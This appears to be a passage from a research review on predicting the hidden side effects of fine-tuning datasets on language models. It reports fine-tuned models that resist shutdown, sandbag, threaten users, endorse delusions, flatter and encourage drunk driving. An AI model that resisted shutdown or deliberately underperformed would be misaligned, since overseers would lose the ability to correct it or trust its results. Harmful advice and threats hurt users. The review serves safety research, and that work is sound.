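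The four methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 of them passed further checks, including scoring by a stronger judge. One dataset consists of recipes, homework help and similar everyday advice. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could drive home. Fine-tuning raised the model's score for encouraging drunk driving from 0.102 to 0.224.

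Many of the effects are small. One dataset was counted as making the model threaten the user because three of 96 responses contained some kind of threat. Some effects were also partly due to chance. When Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 75 percent again raised the target behaviour above its starting level.

The researchers then fine-tuned five other models, three from the same family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the datasets. Of the datasets, 72 percent increased the behaviour in all five models. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, and a developer could use a small model to look for side effects that a larger one might have.

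That approach is less reliable for the side effects that are hardest to foresee. Of the datasets whose effects AI auditors had predicted correctly, 84 percent affected all five models, compared with 53 percent of those that all three auditors had gotten wrong. Some of the surprising effects may have been flukes in the original model, which would make them hard to predict and unlikely to transfer.

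### Could anyone have predicted the effects?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets from the collection and choose which of the eight behaviours each one caused. Four failed an attention check, leaving 21 people who made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
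|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behaviour the dataset was made to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight behaviours the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The results differ because each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. Ye and colleagues discovered these extra behaviours after the study and adopted the broader scoring because naming a real side effect is a correct forecast. Under this scoring, about four of the eight answers were correct on average.

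However, a forecaster can score well under the broader scoring by repeatedly naming a common side effect. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Anyone who gave this answer every time would have scored 67 percent, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it in 64 of the 82 trials in which it missed the target behaviour, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Its 86 percent is therefore less impressive than a comparison with random guessing suggests. It still did far better than the researchers on the target behaviour alone, where this strategy doesn't help.

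GPT-5.6 Sol's 57 percent also depends on how Ye and colleagues chose the datasets. Three AI auditors, including GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort setting, first tried to identify the target of every dataset. For each behaviour, Ye and colleagues then chose eight datasets, two for each possible number of auditors who had succeeded (zero, one, two or three). This fixed the auditors' average accuracy on the chosen datasets at 50 percent, whatever their accuracy on the whole collection.

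Researchers can't use the collection to estimate how common surprising side effects are, because the search favoured datasets with hidden effects. All three auditors missed the target for 20 percent of the collection, but a search that gave surprise more weight could have produced a higher figure. To measure how common these effects are, researchers would have to choose ordinary training datasets at random and test for many behaviours after training on each.

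For the later version of their collection, which covers 18 behaviours, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary training data. This alone raised some behaviours above their starting level. A dataset now qualifies only if a model trained on it exceeds the average of these 40 models for a behaviour by three standard deviations. This stricter rule helps to separate the effects of particular data from those of fine-tuning in general.

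### One dataset, several side effects

The researchers tested the 540 datasets from the later version on all 18 behaviours. Among those that caused their target behaviour again, 96 percent also caused at least one other behaviour, and the average number of others was four. Three behaviours each appeared with more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown (71 percent), endorsing a user's delusions (68 percent) and arguing for faster AI development (56 percent). Excluding these three, the average number of others was 2.2.

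These results form an 18-by-18 table of how often a dataset made for one behaviour also causes each of the others. It resembles a breeder's table of correlated responses, although Ye and colleagues do not make that comparison. A breeder's table would also need the size of each change and, for a forecast, a way to calculate the entries before selection. The entries here may also depend on the search method, since another method could find datasets that cause the same target behaviour but have different side effects.

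### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Wang and colleagues look for side effects of fine-tuning data before training a model on it. They run the original model on the training examples and average its internal activity. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and record how its answers change. If the training data contains a hidden preference, the added activity may make it show in the answers.

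The method was tested on datasets that looked unrelated to the preferences they encouraged. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

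The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but greatly underestimated the change, and the one for New York City got the direction wrong. Adding more of the average activity did not fix the underestimate for Reagan, because at high strengths the model produced repetitive nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result as the forecast. A developer working before training would not know which strength to choose, so the method would probably be less accurate in practice. Its main advantage is speed. The panda forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

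Another approach uses persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's internal activity. Researchers can find the vector for "evil" by recording the model's activity when they instruct it to be evil and subtracting its activity when they instruct it to be kind. They can then use such vectors to screen training data before fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence that such directions play a causal role. The researchers found a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused misalignment of up to 45.4 percent.

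In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as other learning does. They dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. To test their explanation, they collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activity on each prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another AI model rated how evil the model's response to each prompt was.

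Prompts closer to the training data received more evil responses, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only -0.07 for the original models, so these prompts were not already receiving worse answers before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

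Li and colleagues made two choices that may make their correlation look stronger than it would be in a real forecast. They reported results from the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They also plotted average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts.

Developers also can't use the measure to determine whether a dataset is harmful. It uses only the training prompts, so good and bad medical advice in reply to the same questions would give identical distances. If the data does cause misalignment, the measure can help forecast where it will appear.

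Li and colleagues found that the format of the data also affects misalignment. They rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

The internal direction associated with misalignment also depended on the format of the training data. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (-0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. These results conflict with the idea that one "evil" direction works for every dataset, but not with the finding that some datasets share directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent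 misalignment as an open question, partly because studies use different training set-ups.

### Learning from earlier side effects

A forecaster can also learn from the results of earlier fine-tuning runs. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of this approach with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one of these behaviours. To count, the increase must also be larger than the model's normal change after training on harmless data.

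Their forecasting system uses four pieces of information:

- how often the behaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how strongly and consistently the dataset encourages that behaviour, as judged by an AI model that inspects the data
- how strongly the dataset encourages whichever of the 16 behaviours it encourages most
- how often the model showed the behaviour before fine-tuning

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these into a probability. Chen and colleagues fitted it on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with datasets left out of the fitting. They measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

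| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models given a description and 100 examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| AI model trained on earlier results | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four pieces of information | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the four pieces of information | 0.80 |

The regression's probabilities were also more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with an average squared error of 0.134 compared with 0.206. The behaviour increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, so giving every case a probability of 22 percent would have produced an error of 0.173. The regression's error was 23 percent lower than that of this constant forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was higher than the constant forecast's, even though it ranked the cases well.

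The regression relies almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push towards any bad behaviour. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that side effects come in groups. The system is therefore better understood as a detector of generally harmful data, adjusted for how common each behaviour is, than as a detailed forecast of how one behaviour responds to another.

The 426 test cases come from only nine datasets, so they provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would. Six of the datasets are versions of one collection of conversations, some with flattering answers mixed in. The ranking score stayed near 0.80 when Chen and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random instead. All the datasets were for supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to RL.

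Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data usually chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice tests. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. They had trained the forecaster on multiple-choice results, which may not reflect how a model behaves in a conversation.

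### Finding side effects that nobody listed

Most of these tests give the forecaster a list of possible behaviours. Ye and colleagues also ran a harder version in which Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggested up to four side effects without a list. Another copy of the model compared its suggestions with the target behaviour. The best suggestion matched fully for 19 percent of the datasets, partly for 37 percent and weakly for 25 percent, and no suggestion matched for the remaining 19 percent.

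These suggestions could help a developer decide what to test, but many would be false leads. In the later collection, a suggestion matched a given behaviour 19 percent of the time when the dataset caused that behaviour and 7 percent of the time when it did not. The search for datasets had rewarded hidden effects, so the success rate might be higher on ordinary data.

Chen and colleagues also suggest, but have not yet tested, that a forecaster could predict whether a dataset will cause any bad behaviour at all, using the signal for the harmful behaviour that the dataset most strongly encourages. To test whether this works for unlisted behaviours, they propose leaving some behaviours out when fitting the forecaster and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

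After training, a developer can search directly for differences between the original and modified models. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give both models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then tries to use this description to tell which model wrote each new response. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a statistical test, corrected for the large number of descriptions they tried.

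In one test, researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities, then searched for the difference using prompts about other subjects. At least one description identified the personality in every run, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups revealed it. The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning. With one set of prompts, about 108 of 135 descriptions passed the test, compared with 41 after a much narrower change to a model's knowledge.

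The hidden personalities were probably easier to find than many real side effects. If a model threatens users in three of 96 responses, a sample of 20 will contain about 0.6 threats on average. The search also can't find a behaviour that none of its prompts brings out. Ye and colleagues' models, for instance, became distressed when users criticised them, so a search using only friendly questions could miss the change.

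### Could these methods forecast capabilities?

Chen and colleagues' approach would be the easiest to adapt. A researcher could replace the 16 bad behaviours with benchmarks and predict, for example, whether a dataset will raise a model's hacking score more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Logistic regression could again combine an AI model's reading of the data with results from weaker models. The researcher would need many fine-tuning runs, including some on data unrelated to the skill, with benchmark scores from before and after each run.

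Wang and colleagues' method would probably work only for skills that a model already has. Adding activity can change which knowledge a model uses, but it doesn't replace practice during training. If a model learns a new way to write exploits during training, the method may give no sign of it beforehand. Persona vectors have a similar limitation, because instructions to act like an expert can't supply missing expertise.

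*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, described in the section on RL, tried a related method on capabilities. The method worked fairly well for supervised fine-tuning but failed for RL. That failure matters especially for forecasts of hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill rose steadily with the amount of RL.

Anyone adapting these methods will also need to distinguish a model that has lost a skill from one that is unwilling to use it. Wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems, one of the behaviours in Ye and colleagues' later collection, could have either cause. Chen and colleagues' list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures capability alongside misalignment and compares each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one, which makes such cases easier to recognise.
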